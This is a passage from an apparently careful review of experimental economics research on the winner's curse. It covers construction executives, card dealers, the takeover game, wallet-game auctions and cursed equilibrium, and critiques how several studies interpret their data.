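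The correction for selection also grows with the number of bidders. In the laboratory design, it is a third of ε with two bidders and three-quarters of ε with seven. Currier (2025), in *Competition and the Cost of U.S. Infrastructure*, found that a third of state highway contracts awarded between 2002 and 2024 had only one or two bidders. Many highway contractors may therefore need a smaller correction than the executives did in the laboratory, although Houston building projects in the 1980s may have attracted more bidders.

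### Rules that work in one trade

Dyer and colleagues believe that the executives had also learned rules of thumb that helped them avoid the winner's curse in construction but could not be applied in the laboratory. They attribute the executives' success to detailed knowledge of a particular market rather than an understanding of the theory.

A contractor could learn such a rule without having heard of the winner's curse. Suppose she compares her estimates with the final costs of her past school buildings and finds that she usually underestimated by 6%. She sees final costs only for jobs she won, so the 6% already includes the effect of selection. If she adds 6% to her next estimate for a school, she makes roughly the right correction while believing she is just allowing for the usual surprises.

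A construction executive's rule for setting her markup depends on conditions she may not recognize. It could fail if she faced twice as many rivals or moved into work with less precise estimates. In the laboratory, she would have no past projects, drawings, or familiar clients and subcontractors to draw on. The number of rivals and the possible error in the estimates would be in the instructions, but she would have no experience turning those two numbers into a markup.

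Kagel and Levin compare this with research on chess. Chess experts remember the positions of far more pieces than novices do when the pieces are arranged as they might be in a real game, because the experts recognize familiar groups. The advantage disappears when the pieces are in random positions. Kagel and Levin argue that expertise usually depends on its context, and that people rarely transfer what they have learned to a very different setting without specific training.

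Another experiment with contractors suggests that professionals and students respond similarly to some features of bidding, but it did not test for the winner's curse. Oo (2016), in *On the external validity of construction bidding experiment*, compared 24 Australian students with 49 professionals from Hong Kong and Singapore. Participants decided whether to bid for 20 hypothetical buildings, and at what markup, in a boom and in a recession. The students and both groups of professionals bid more often in the recession. Oo gave everyone an unbiased cost estimate, so nobody won because of an unusually low one.

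Oo concludes that the students were similar enough to the professionals to replace them in such experiments. However, Oo left bids more than 25% above the cost estimate out of the analysis of markups. In the boom scenario, this removed 47% of the students' bids but only 5% of the Hong Kong professionals' bids and 14% of the Singapore professionals' bids. Students and professionals may have responded in the same direction but had very different ideas of a realistic price.

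### Knowledge or protection?

Dyer and Kagel's explanation combines learned rules with protection from the consequences of low bids. Harrison and List (2007), in *Naturally Occurring Markets and Exogenous Laboratory Experiments*, treat these as rival hypotheses. If contractors rely on learned rules, their original bids should usually be adequate, before any withdrawal or renegotiation. If they rely on the trade's institutions, those bids could be as poor as the ones in the laboratory, and contractors would survive because they didn't have to bear the full cost.

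The executives' laboratory results fit both explanations. The experiment removed their familiar information and their ways out of a bad bid at the same time, so the results don't show which change hurt them more. The executives earned far less than the equilibrium profit even though the instructions contained everything they needed to apply a general theory, which is evidence against their having learned one. The best evidence that some useful caution carried over from their trade is that they raised their offers modestly when the number of bidders grew, but their recent losses could also explain the increase.

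The interviews support a role for learning, because contractors who still suffer large losses have a reason to price jobs carefully. But successful executives may overrate their skill and underrate luck or protection. Surviving firms are also not a random sample. Dyer and colleagues acknowledge that good bidding rules could spread because firms with bad ones go bankrupt, even if no individual firm learns much.

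A contractor can stay in business for decades while earning less than it could on every job, so survival does not show that contractors avoid the winner's curse completely. To measure the curse, researchers would need to compare firms' original cost estimates with the final costs of the jobs they won, excluding the costs of later changes to the work. Firms rarely publish their estimates, and a low final profit could also result from bad management or bad weather.

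The evidence supports Dyer and colleagues' view that professionals can succeed without understanding selection. It gives much less support to the stronger claim that learned rules, rather than institutions or cost differences, mainly protect contractors. The researchers expect that, if the rules do matter, the winner's curse will be worst in new markets, in markets with high turnover, and among people who bid too rarely to learn from experience.

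Harrison and List ran an experiment that could separate the two explanations. Sports card dealers bid on goods they knew, but without their usual ways out of a bad deal. If the dealers still avoided losses, those ways out could not be the whole reason for professionals' success.

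## Sports-card dealers in familiar and unfamiliar roles

Like contractors, sports-card dealers have ways out of a bad purchase. According to Harrison and List, some auctioneers refund buyers who return a lot within a set number of days, and dealers can punish each other at later shows for breaking the trade's unwritten conventions. The two economists removed these protections by running sealed-bid auctions at a card show in Tucson, Arizona. They assumed that dealers who stay in business don't keep losing money, so if dealers overbid in these auctions, the protections had probably been preventing losses in their ordinary trading.

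### Auctions in a side room

Harrison and List approached people as they arrived at the show and invited them to a nearby room for about an hour. They used a survey to identify the dealers. Most of the procedure followed the standard laboratory design, and the item for sale was fictitious. The experimenters drew its value only once, from a range of $40 to $200, and used the result, $94.33, in every paid auction. Signals could be wrong by up to $6 or $12. Each bidder's sheet also gave the lowest and highest values consistent with her signal.

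Participants did at least ten practice auctions and saw the results, then bid once for real money. In some auctions, everyone received a signal. In others, one bidder was an insider, who learned the exact value, and the rest were outsiders, who received signals and knew that they faced an insider. The experimenters assigned dealers and non-dealers to these two roles at random.

They also auctioned real packs of baseball cards on the floor of the show. The table gives the number of participants in each treatment, counting dealers and non-dealers together. Each person took part in only one treatment.

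| | 4 bidders | 7 bidders |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious item, all have signals, ε = $6 | 48 | 49 |
| Fictitious item, all have signals, ε = $12 | 48 | 49 |
| Fictitious item, one insider, ε = $6 | 56 | 49 |
| Fictitious item, one insider, ε = $12 | 56 | – |
| Card packs, only dealers or only non-dealers | 64 | – |
| Card packs, one dealer and three non-dealers | 60 | – |

### When nobody knew more than the others

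When everyone had a signal, dealers rarely bid above the break-even level, and non-dealers did so significantly more often. Harrison and List show the shares only in a bar chart. On average, dealers bid $2.23 less than non-dealers in groups of four and almost $2.40 less in groups of seven.

According to the article, dealers in groups of four reduced their bids by 93% of ε and non-dealers by 40%. These percentages seem to describe how much bids fell for each extra dollar of ε, not the total reduction. If they were totals, the average gap between the two groups would be almost $4.80, about twice the actual gap.

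The article's regression gives a better idea of the total, and the next table uses it to estimate how far below a typical signal people bid. The published coefficients are rounded, so the estimates could be off by up to about a dollar.

| | Break-even shading | Non-dealers | Dealers | Equilibrium shading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bidders, ε = $6 | $3.60 | $3.70 | $4.60 | $6.00 |
| 7 bidders, ε = $6 | $4.50 | $3.70 | $5.10 | $6.00 |
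| 4 bidders, ε = $12 | $7.20 | $7.40 | $10.30 | $12.00 |
| 7 bidders, ε = $12 | $9.00 | $7.50 | $10.70 | $12.00 |

The average non-dealer shaded bids about enough to break even against three rivals, but too little against six. Dealers shaded their bids by more than the break-even amount in all four cases.

Harrison and List do not report average profits for each group. But the item was always worth $94.33, so a winner's profit was $94.33 minus the price, which they analyze in another regression. If that regression's "dealer" variable marks auctions that dealers won, it implies that with ε = $6, winning dealers earned about $2.80 in groups of four and $1.60 in groups of seven, close to the average equilibrium profits of $2.40 and $1.50. It also implies that winning non-dealers lost about $0.10 in groups of four and $1.30 in groups of seven.

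With ε = $12, the implied profits are $7.30 and $2.30 for dealers, and the implied losses are $1.10 and $6.20 for non-dealers. These estimates are much less precise than those with ε = $6. The standard errors behind them are about three times as large, probably because prices vary more when signals can be further from the true value. The dealers' $7.30 profit probably includes some luck, since equilibrium bidding earns $4.80 on average.

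The non-dealers had seen the results of the same practice auctions, so practice alone can't explain why the dealers did better, though the dealers may have learned more from it. Ten practice rounds with results is more preparation than the novices in the earlier laboratory experiments had before they bid for money. The experiment is therefore a weak test of whether skill carries over immediately.

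In the instructions, the experimenters warned participants that they could lose money but did not mention a starting balance to cover losses. They ran a second, unannounced experiment afterward to make sure everyone went home with a gain. Some bidders may have doubted that they would have to pay for a loss. This could have raised bids in general, but it would explain the gap between the groups only if dealers took the threat of losses more seriously.

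### Facing a bidder who knows the value

Harrison and List regard auctions without an insider as a familiar setting for dealers, who are used to knowing at least as much as the people they trade with. A dealer who bids as an outsider against an insider is at a disadvantage, which they say rarely happens at a card show. They mainly compare dealers in these two roles.

Dealers bid above break-even more often when they were outsiders. The share who did so rose by 24 percentage points after adjusting for ε and the number of bidders, reaching between a quarter and a third. Harrison and List conclude that dealers have a rule of thumb that works for an abstract item as well as for cards, but only in a role that resembles their usual one.

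The evidence for the second half of this conclusion is weaker than the 24-point rise suggests, because dealers may not have bid much differently in the unfamiliar role. Harrison and List found no significant change in how far, in dollars, dealers' bids were above or below the break-even level. Their regressions also imply that, with four bidders and ε = $12, dealers shaded their bids by about $10.40 as outsiders, almost the same as without an insider.

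Adding an insider also lowered the threshold for counting a bid as too high. An insider never overestimates the item, so an outsider who beats her is especially likely to have a signal well above the true value. Harrison and List calculate that, if the insider makes the most of her knowledge, an outsider in a group of four has to bid 69% of ε below his signal to break even, compared with 60% when everyone has a signal. With ε = $12, the required reduction rises from $7.20 to $8.28. A dealer who bid $8 below his signal in both kinds of auction would count as overbidding only when there was an insider. Harrison and List don't report how much of the rise in overbidding comes from such cases.

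Even if dealers did bid worse as outsiders, that may be because the role is harder for everyone. Non-dealers are a useful comparison because they are used to trading with people who know more than they do. They overbid more often than the dealers, although they should have done at least as well if familiarity with the role mattered most. In groups of four with ε = $12, their average shading fell from about $7.40 to $5.60 when there was an insider.

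The insiders faced no selection problem, and none of them bid more than the item was worth. Their presence raised the average price by $2.11, which reduced the winner's average profit by the same amount. Auction theory also predicts a higher price in this design, because an insider usually prevents outsiders from winning the item very cheaply.

### Unopened packs of baseball cards

For the auctions on the show floor, Harrison and List chose a product dealers knew well, a sealed pack of ten baseball cards from 1990. The set had 264 different cards, so the chance that a pack contained Sammy Sosa's rookie card was about 3.8%. That card sold for more than $350 in nearly perfect condition, but fewer than one copy in ten was that good. Participants could inspect the pack for as long as they liked before writing down a bid. All said they would open it if they won.

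In auctions among bidders of the same kind, dealers bid an average of $3.10 and non-dealers $4.31, a difference that could be due to chance. When one dealer faced three non-dealers, and everyone knew this, dealers bid an average of $3.68 and non-dealers $5.99, a statistically significant difference. Non-dealers won these mixed auctions about ten times as often as dealers, compared with the three times expected by chance.

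The non-dealers bid more when they faced a dealer. In theory this is a mistake, since an outsider should bid about the same whether or not there is an insider. Perhaps they felt they had to bid more to beat an expert.

These auctions, however, are a weak test of the winner's curse. Shops sold the same pack for about $10, and websites for $9. Anyone who knew this did not need to estimate the pack's value from its wrapper, and a winner who paid $6 got a bargain, whatever her rivals thought. Few non-dealers and no dealers bid more than $10. Harrison and List acknowledge that they can't calculate a break-even bid for the packs, because bidders valued them differently. The auctions show that dealers bid less for familiar goods, but not that they correct for selection, so the evidence that skill carries over has to come from the side room.

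### Skill or a habit of buying cheaply?

The dealers' results are surprising given earlier research. Kagel (2009), in *Laboratory Experiments*, writes that learning is hard to transfer even to moderately different situations, and calls the auction evidence for this overwhelming. Yet the dealers seem to have applied a skill from trading cards to sealed bids for a fictitious item.

The dealers may have carried over a simpler habit of buying cards for less than they can sell them for, which is how they make their living. In an earlier experiment by List and David Lucking-Reiley, dealers bid just under $50 for cards with a retail value of $70. Someone with this habit will bid low in any auction and so avoid many losses, even if she never considers what winning implies about her signal.

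Harrison and List partly answer this objection. Dealers lowered their bids significantly more than non-dealers did when signals became less precise, as a bidder who corrects for selection should. A fixed discount would not produce this pattern. But each bidder's sheet showed the lowest possible value of the item, and a dealer looking for a bargain could have bid a little above that number. Her discount would then have grown as signals became less precise, even if she was not correcting for selection.

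### Why the dealers did better than the building executives

The construction executives lost money in a similar laboratory auction, and several differences between the two experiments could explain why the dealers did not.

The sample of dealers was much larger than the sample of five executives, although each dealer made only one paid bid.

The tasks also suited dealers better than contractors. Contractors rely on details that the laboratory left out, such as an architect's reputation for admitting mistakes in the plans, which Kagel says affects how much a contractor adds to her price. He also notes that contractors' cost estimates for the same job differ much less than oil companies' estimates for the same tract, so contractors may rarely need a large correction. Dealers can apply their rule of paying well below their own estimate without such details. General contractors have less reason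 to develop that rule, because they collect prices from subcontractors and add their own costs rather than buying goods to resell.

Dealers probably learn faster as well. A dealer who buys a sealed pack can open it the same day and see what she paid for, while a contractor may wait months or years to learn the final cost of a building. Harrison and List believe that many experienced traders had bid for unopened packs and suffered the winner's curse. A dealer learns little from one pack because its contents depend on luck, but she can buy many in a year.

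Finally, the dealers who overbid most may have left the trade, which could make the remaining dealers look skilled even if none of them had learned anything. The executives had also survived in their industry, so survival alone can't explain the difference between the groups. But survival might matter more among dealers if contractors can stay in business by withdrawing or renegotiating bad bids.

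Harrison and List's design tests only some of these explanations. It shows that dealers can avoid overbidding without refunds or the threat of punishment at later shows, so they don't stay in business only because of those protections. It can't separate learning from survival, because it compares dealers with non-dealers instead of following new dealers over time. It also doesn't vary how soon dealers find out what a purchase was worth. Because the dealers and executives were in different experiments, differences in the task, practice and payments could account for some of the contrast between them.

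### Other experienced people in the laboratory

Later experiments with experienced people give less reason to expect skill to carry over, though they did not test for the winner's curse. *Behavior in second-price auctions by highly experienced eBay buyers and sellers* describes auctions in which each bidder knew what the item was worth to her and the winner paid the second-highest bid. A bidder's best strategy in such an auction is to bid exactly what the item is worth to her, but even people with long experience on eBay tended not to. The sellers among them tended to bid too low, as one would expect of people used to buying cheaply. The same habit would have protected them from the winner's curse in a common-value auction.

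List later worked on a study with a less encouraging result than the one from Tucson. Levitt, List and Reiley (2010) found that professionals do not play minimax in the laboratory. Playing minimax means choosing moves to limit the damage that the best-playing opponent could do.

Holt and Sherman's "loser's curse" task, in which the mistake is to offer too little, could test whether card dealers understand selection or simply prefer to buy at low prices. A dealer who understood selection would raise her offer, while one who relied on buying cheaply would miss profitable purchases.

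## Offers for a company whose owner knows its value

Holt and Sherman's "loser's curse" task is a variant of the older takeover game, in which a buyer makes one offer for a company whose value only the seller knows. Samuelson and Bazerman introduced the game in *The Winner's Curse in Bilateral Negotiations* (1984), soon after auctioning jars of coins to their students. In its best-known version, nearly everyone makes a positive offer, even though every positive offer loses money on average.

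### What an offer of $60 buys

The participant represents a company that wants to buy another, whose value depends on an oil exploration project. The target is worth between $0 and $100 a share to its present owner, with every value in that range equally likely, and 50% more than that to the buyer. The buyer has to name a price before she knows the result of the exploration. The owner will know the result before responding and will accept any offer that at least covers the company's value to the owner.

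Suppose the bidder offers $60 a share. The owner accepts only if the company is worth $60 or less under present management. Values between $0 and $60 are equally likely, so the companies she can buy are worth $30 a share on average to their owners and $45 to her. She therefore loses $15 a share on average when the owner accepts.

For any offer b up to $100, an accepted company is worth b/2 on average to its owner and 3b/4 to the buyer, who therefore loses a quarter of what she pays. Higher offers are also accepted more often. If refusals count as zero, the average loss is b²/400, or $4 for an offer of $40, $9 for $60 and $16 for $80. An offer above $100 is always accepted, but the company is worth only $75 to the buyer on average, so she loses more than $25. The buyer therefore does best to offer nothing.

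This result is odd because both sides could gain from every sale. When an owner accepts $60, the owner receives on average $30 more than the company was worth to them and the buyer loses $15, so the sale creates $15 in total. If the buyer also knew the value, the two could agree on a price that left both better off. Samuelson and Bazerman point out that buyers' mistakes benefit the two parties taken together, because more companies change hands than if buyers calculated correctly.

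People usually reason that the company is worth $50 on average to its owner and therefore $75 to the buyer, so a price between the two should suit both. A buyer who reasons this way expects to gain $15 by offering $60, but if the owner accepts, she will lose $15 on average. Thaler reports the answers of 123 people who had no money at stake and 66 who did. In both groups, more than 90% made a positive offer, and most offered between $50 and $75. The offers were somewhat lower when people played for money.

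*Same Process, Different Outcomes* (Casari, Zhang and Jackson, 2015) reviewed nine studies of the game, including one with managers and investment bankers. The winner's curse persisted in all of them, even when participants received hints or had unusually strong analytical skills.

### A selection problem without rivals

Like an auction, the takeover game requires contingent reasoning, because the buyer must work out what the owner's acceptance would imply about the company's value. But it omits most of an auction's complications. The buyer has no rivals, so she doesn't need to guess their bids or allow for their number. She knows from the instructions exactly when the owner will accept. In most of the experiments a computer plays the owner, so she also has no reason to be generous.

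A weakness of this game is that the right answer is to offer nothing, and people who have come to an experiment about buying a company may want to make an offer even if they understand the problem. Samuelson and Bazerman also designed a version that avoids this, in which the company is always worth $30 more to the buyer than to the owner. The best offer is then $30. It succeeds 30% of the time, and when it does, the company is worth an average of $15 to the owner and $45 to the buyer, for an average profit of $15. With an offer of $60, the buyer breaks even on average.

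### Five students out of 69

In *An evaluation of learning in the bilateral winner's curse*, Ball, Bazerman and Carroll (1991) tested whether practice helps by having 69 MBA students at Northwestern University play 20 rounds for money. After each round, the students learned the company's true value, whether the owner had accepted, and how much they had made or lost.

According to Thaler, who described an early version of the study, only five students had learned to offer $1 or less by the end, starting on average in the eighth round. The others showed no sign of learning, and the average offer drifted upward in the last few rounds.

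The results of single rounds are a poor guide in this game. The table shows what can happen to a buyer who offers $60.

| Company's value to its owner | Chance | Result for the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| $0 to $40 | 40% | Buys, and loses $30 on average |
| $40 to $60 | 20% | Buys, and gains $15 on average |
| Above $60 | 40% | No purchase |

One purchase in three therefore makes a profit. Charness and Levin (2009) note in *The Origin of the Winner's Curse* that the proportion is the same for other offers, because the buyer gains whenever the value lies between two-thirds of her offer and the full offer. After three purchases, she has a 70% chance of having profited at least once.

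Over 20 rounds, though, a buyer who always offers $60 makes about 12 purchases, loses money on eight of them, and ends up $180 a share behind on average. Fewer than one such buyer in 20 would be lucky enough to come out ahead. Students who added up their results should have noticed that something was wrong.

Learning from experience what to do instead is much harder. An offer of $50 loses an average of $6.25 per round, compared with $9.00 for an offer of $60. But results vary so much that a buyer would have to try each offer almost 400 times before the difference was twice as large as the chance error in measuring it. Even if she learned the true value every round and worked out what both offers would have earned, she would need about 50 rounds.

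Hindsight also encourages high offers. An offer of exactly what the company turned out to be worth would always have earned the buyer half that amount. A buyer whose offer was too low for a company worth $80 can see that offering $80 would have made her $40. If she always switched to the offer that would have been best in the previous round, her offers would average $50 and she would keep losing money.

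### More rounds, more help, and averages

In 2007, Brit Grosskopf, Yoella Bereby-Meyer and Bazerman had people from the Boston area play 100 rounds and tried several ways to help them understand the game. In some versions, the company was worth more than twice as much to the buyer as to the owner. If the owner accepts, the company is worth on average half the offer to the owner and therefore more than the full offer to the buyer, so the best offer is $100. The researchers hoped that people who compared the versions would notice what made the difference. They also showed participants a full history of their choices and results, and replaced the computer with a human opponent. To their surprise, none of this improved people's understanding.

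A full history of results still contains all their noise. In *Overcoming the winner's curse* (2008), Bereby-Meyer and Grosskopf attributed the curse's persistence partly to the variability of the environment. Their experiment also ran for 100 rounds, but some participants received average results, either alone or with the details.

Fudenberg and Peysakhovich reported in *Recency, Records and Recaps* (2014) that the averages helped, and then investigated why. They recruited participants on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and excluded the roughly one in four who failed a quiz on the rules. The game resembled the version with a fixed $30 advantage, but used points. An item was worth 0 to 10 points to a computerized seller and always 3 points more to the buyer, so the best offer was 3 and the break-even offer was 6.

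After 20 rounds of practice, participants still offered 5.15 points on average over the last ten rounds, down only slightly from 5.59 in the first five. Someone who always offered 5.15 would earn about half the maximum expected profit. The participants' offers would earn only about a tenth of the maximum, because they also varied widely. Knowing that all values were equally likely made no difference.

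In another version, the item was worth 6 points more to the buyer than to the seller, and the best offer was also 6. Participants offered 6.02 on average, but they may have done so without understanding the game. Fudenberg and Peysakhovich simulated learners who gave most weight to their latest results, and these learners offered far too much in the first version and nearly the right amount in this one.

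The participants did react strongly to recent results. Even in the last ten rounds, they raised their offer by 0.4 points on average after a refusal and lowered it by 0.27 after a purchase. The next experiment revealed the item's value after refusals as well, in case people had wrong ideas about the items they were missing, but this did not help. A very high or very low value changed the next offer, but the effect was no longer detectable two rounds later.

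The last experiment tried to give people a larger sample by showing them either the values of refused items or averages that summarized their purchases. All participants played the 3-point version for 30 rounds.

| Feedback in each round | Average offer, last ten rounds (best offer: 3) |
|---|---|
| One seller, full result | 5.02 |
| Ten sellers, all ten results | 5.22 |
| Ten sellers, average profit and average value of the items bought | 4.02 |

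Ten detailed results helped bidders no more than one did. The averages moved offers about halfway to the best offer. In this game the cost of a wrong offer grows with the square of the error, so halving the error removes three-quarters of the cost. Offers also varied less around the best offer.

Both groups with ten sellers had the information they needed, so the improvement must come from the summary. Fudenberg and Peysakhovich conclude that people both forget old results and fail to turn many results into a useful figure. A later theory, in *Limited Memory, Learning, and Stochastic Choice* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2026), gives memory a larger role. It shows that people who recall only a random part of their experience would react too little to large samples, which could also explain why ten separate results did not help.

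Besides reducing noise, the summary gave buyers the average value of the items they had bought, which they fail to work out for themselves. A buyer who offers 5 points and repeatedly reads that her purchases were worth about 2.5 to their sellers no longer has to infer an item's likely value from the seller's acceptance. Her better offers therefore don't show that she could solve a similar new problem without the summary.

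Outside the laboratory, people could calculate such averages themselves. The economist David Levine has argued that people have paper and computers to help them with most important decisions. Fudenberg and Peysakhovich reply that people also lose a lot of money by giving too much weight to recent experience when they manage credit cards or buy shares, where they could easily keep records. They regard the question as unsettled. In any case, a record of averages is useful only to someone who has made many comparable decisions.

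### Cards instead of a company

Gary Charness and Dan Levin removed the seller from the takeover game, so that students could not go wrong by misjudging another person's knowledge or motives. Students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, saw 100 cards on a screen, with values from 0 to 99. The computer turned the cards over and shuffled them, and each student named a bid and picked a card. If her bid was at least the card's value, she paid the bid and received one and a half times the value. Otherwise she paid and received nothing.

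Students still bid too much. Across sessions, the average bid was between 29 and 39, and between 8% and 40% of bids were zero. Students bid zero more often when the instructions were more detailed, and when they had first played 30 rounds of an easier version.

That version had only two kinds of card, half worth 0 and half worth 99. A bid of 50 makes no sense because it buys only the worthless cards, for 50 each. The only sensible candidates are 0, which earns nothing, and 99, which is equally likely to gain 49.5 or lose 99. More than 80% of bids were 0 or 99 (or 100, from students unsure about ties), so most students could rule out the pointless bids. But only 30% to 59% of bids were zero, and many students chose the high bid, which loses 24.75 on average. Charness and Levin observe that a little sophistication may be worse than none, since a student who naively bids 68 in the version with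 100 values loses less than half as much.

To check whether students bid too much because they disliked bidding zero, the researchers raised all the values by 20. With 100 cards from 20 to 119, a successful bid b earns 15 − b/4 on average. The break-even bid is therefore 60, and the best bid is 40, which wins a card about one time in five. Students could now bid above zero and expect a profit. Yet 83% of bids were above 40 with short instructions and 88% with detailed ones. The average bids, 63 and 68, were above even the break-even level, so a dislike of bidding zero can't explain them.

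The students may have understood the odds and enjoyed the gamble. To test this, Charness and Levin offered 86 other people a choice between four lotteries that matched bids in the two-value games. For instance, one lottery paid $4.95 or cost $9.90 on a coin toss, just like a bid of 99. People choosing among the lotteries could see the possible outcomes, which bidders had to work out for themselves.

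| | Best bid in the card game | Matching choice among lotteries |
|---|---|---|
| Cards worth 0 or 99 | 30% to 59% | 85% |
| Cards worth 20 or 119 | 49% to 58% | 75% |

A taste for gambling may explain why 15% to 25% of people did not choose the best lottery, but it can't explain most of the overbidding with cards. The comparison is imperfect because each person chose a lottery only once, whereas bidders had 30 rounds and might have tried something different out of boredom. Boredom is a weaker explanation in the version with cards worth 20 or 119, because the best bid bought a card half the time and always made a profit when it did. The gap between cards and lotteries was smaller in that version, but it remained.

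Charness and Levin conclude that the winner's curse comes from a general difficulty with contingent reasoning, made worse by trouble with probabilities. Their conclusion counts against theories in which the curse comes only from mistaken beliefs about other people.

The students' bidding changed little over 60 rounds, although they saw every card they picked and had a record of earlier results on the screen. In the version with values from 20 to 119, they lowered their next bid 52% of the time after a loss and raised it 46% of the time after failing to buy. Even after a profit, they lowered their bids more often than they raised them. Over the whole session, increases and decreases were almost equally common, so bids kept changing but showed no overall trend.

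### Groups of three

Companies rarely leave a takeover to one person. Casari, Zhang and Jackson tested whether discussion helps, with 135 students at Purdue University and a computer as the seller. The company had one of five possible values in an easy version of the game and one of 100, from 21 to 120, in a hard version. Everyone played six rounds alone. For the next 20, some continued alone and others formed fixed groups of three.

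In each round, the group members proposed offers, explained them if they wished, and discussed them by text for up to two minutes. They then had three attempts to agree unanimously on an offer. If all three failed, the group made no offer and earned nothing.

The table compares the first six rounds, when everyone decided alone, with the last eight. A losing offer is one that loses money on average.

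| | Near-best offers, first six rounds | Near-best offers, last eight rounds | Losing offers, first six rounds | Losing offers, last eight rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, individuals | 36% | 35% | 20% | 19% |
| Easy, groups | 31% | 52% | 18% | 11% |
| Hard, individuals | 16% | 23% | 70% | 68% |
| Hard, groups | 22% | 18% | 64% | 49% |

Individuals did not improve significantly in either version. In the easy version, offers clearly improved as soon as people started deciding in groups. In the hard version, forming groups made offers worse at first. In the first six rounds of group decisions, only 7% of offers were near the best one and 75% were losing offers.

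If a member who had worked out the answer had always explained it to the other two, individual results suggest that about two-thirds of group offers in the easy version would have been near the best one, but only half were. In the hard version, the expected share was 53% and the actual share was 13%. When members disagreed, the group usually settled on the middle proposal or something close to it, in 77% of cases in the easy version and 68% in the hard one.

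A three-member group that picks the middle proposal makes a losing offer roughly when at least two members propose one. If 20% of people make this mistake, a random group will make it only about 10% of the time. If 70% do, the group figure is 78%. Picking the middle proposal therefore makes groups less likely than individuals to make an error when few people make it, but more likely when most people do.

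Casari and colleagues advise caution about using groups for difficult problems, but groups in the hard version improved with practice. They cut their losing offers from 75% to 49%, a statistically significant improvement, while individuals stayed near 68%. These figures come from only ten groups and 15 individuals, and the groups' final results were not significantly better than their members' results had been alone.

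Each member could also have blocked a bad offer by refusing to agree, which would have left the group with zero instead of an expected loss, but no group ever failed to agree. If members who had proposed profitable offers had always blocked losing ones, losing offers would have fallen from about 10% to 1.5% in the easy version. In the hard version they would have fallen only from about 60% to 48%, because all three members had proposed a losing offer in nearly half of the rounds.

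## Experiments on why bidders ignore what winning tells them

Students overpaid for cards even when they had no seller or rivals to misjudge, which suggests that contingent reasoning is hard in itself. Bidders in an auction may also misunderstand how rivals' bids depend on those rivals' signals, misjudge the item's value before considering what they can infer from winning, or pay extra to beat other people. These mistakes can all lead to the same bid but would need different remedies, so economists have designed auctions that remove one difficulty at a time.

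### Bidding for two wallets

In the wallet game, two people each have a wallet that is equally likely to contain $30 or $80. Each looks into her own wallet and then bids for the contents of both. The higher bidder receives the total, which is $60, $110 or $160, and pays the other's bid.

A naive bidder with $30 reasons that the other wallet contains $55 on average, so she bids $85. With $80, she bids $135. If both people bid this way, a bidder with $30 can win only when the other wallet also contains $30, and she then pays $85 for a total of $60.

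In equilibrium, each person bids twice what is in her own wallet. A small change in her bid matters only if the two bids are almost equal. If both follow the same rule, equal bids mean equal wallets, so a bidder with $30 should value the pair at $60 and a bidder with $80 at $160. The naive bid is therefore too high when her wallet holds little and too low when it holds a lot. This means the game can separate naive bidding from the thrill of winning, as Holt and Sherman's "loser's curse" task did.

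In 2005, Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin proposed cursed equilibrium as another explanation for the naive bid. A cursed bidder knows how often her rivals make each bid, but underestimates how much their bids depend on their signals. The parameter χ (chi) measures this error. She believes that with probability χ a rival's bid is unrelated to the rival's signal, and that with probability 1 − χ the bid follows the rival's actual rule. She chooses the best bid given this belief.

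In the wallet game, a cursed bidder who imagines a tie gives a weight of 1 − χ to the possibility that the other wallet matches hers and a weight of χ to its average of $55. If her own wallet contains w, she bids

(1 − χ) × 2w + χ × (w + 55).

| | Bid with $30 | Bid with $80 | Winner's average profit if both bid this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium (χ = 0) | $60.00 | $160.00 | $25.00 |
| Partly cursed (χ = 0.5) | $72.50 | $147.50 | $18.75 |
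| Fully cursed (χ = 1) | $85.00 | $135.00 | $12.50 |

The fully cursed bids are the same as the naive ones. A person who bids $85 may never have considered what she could learn from winning, or she may have considered it and wrongly concluded that she would learn nothing. Crawford and Iriberri's model also predicts a bid of $85 if the bidder expects her rival to bid at random. To separate these explanations, an experimenter has to change the situation and see whether the bids change.

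### How people bid in the wallet game

Christopher Avery and John Kagel tested the game with sealed bids in 1997. They called the naive rule "expected value bidding" and found prices above the equilibrium level. *An experimental study of a continuous Japanese-English auction for the wallet game* (Georgalos, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2025) used the amounts in the example, in tokens, with a price that rose one token at a time until one of the two bidders dropped out. The 48 students, at Lancaster University, played 20 rounds with changing partners and saw the total and both profits after each round.

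| Contents of the wallets | Average price | Naive price | Equilibrium price | Winners who lost money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 30 | 82.35 | 85 | 60 | 84% |
| 30 and 80 | 94.33 | 85 | 60 | 18% |
| 80 and 80 | 135.20 | 135 | 160 | 6% |

Winners lost money in 31% of the auctions. Prices showed no clear trend over the 20 rounds, which indicates that winners did not learn from their results how to avoid losses.

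When the wallets matched, average prices were very close to the naive ones, but few individuals followed the naive rule consistently. When a student lost an auction, the price at which she left shows how high she was willing to go. The median student left within ten tokens of the naive price in only 12% of these auctions, and within ten tokens of the equilibrium price in 21%. Because individual bidding was so erratic, the averages are weak evidence that people were fully cursed or followed any other single rule.

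### Showing people how their rival bids

If people overbid because they have wrong beliefs about their rivals, they should do better when they know how a rival bids. Ivanov, Levin and Niederle tested this in *Can Relaxation of Beliefs Rationalize the Winner's Curse?* (2010) by having students bid against themselves.

Two bidders each received a whole number from 0 to 10, and the item was worth the higher of the two numbers. The higher bidder won and paid the other's bid. Bidding less than one's own number can't help, because the item is always worth at least that much. If neither bidder bids below their own number, bidding above it can't help either. Suppose a bidder with a 4 bids 6 and wins only because of the extra 2. Her rival must have bid between 4 and 6, and his number can't be higher than his bid, so she pays at least what the item is worth. A fully cursed bidder with a 4 would nonetheless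 bid 5.91, the item's average value if the rival's number could be anything from 0 to 10.

In the first part, each student bid once with each of the 11 possible numbers, against other students and without seeing any results. In the second part, she bid against a computer that copied her own bids from the first part, and she knew this. A student who had overbid throughout the first part could now do no better than bid her own number.

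Of the 134 students, 62 overbid in most auctions in the first part. In the second part, 38 of them still overbid most of the time, and only 13 switched to mostly bidding their own number or less. The median bids of those who kept overbidding did not fall.

One version displayed each student's earlier bids on the screen, in case she had forgotten them. This made no difference. Of the 18 overbidders in that version, 10 kept overbidding, compared with 14 of 25 without the display. Another version didn't allow students to bid below their own number, so they could be sure that no rival would do so. Those who overbid did so by about as much as before.

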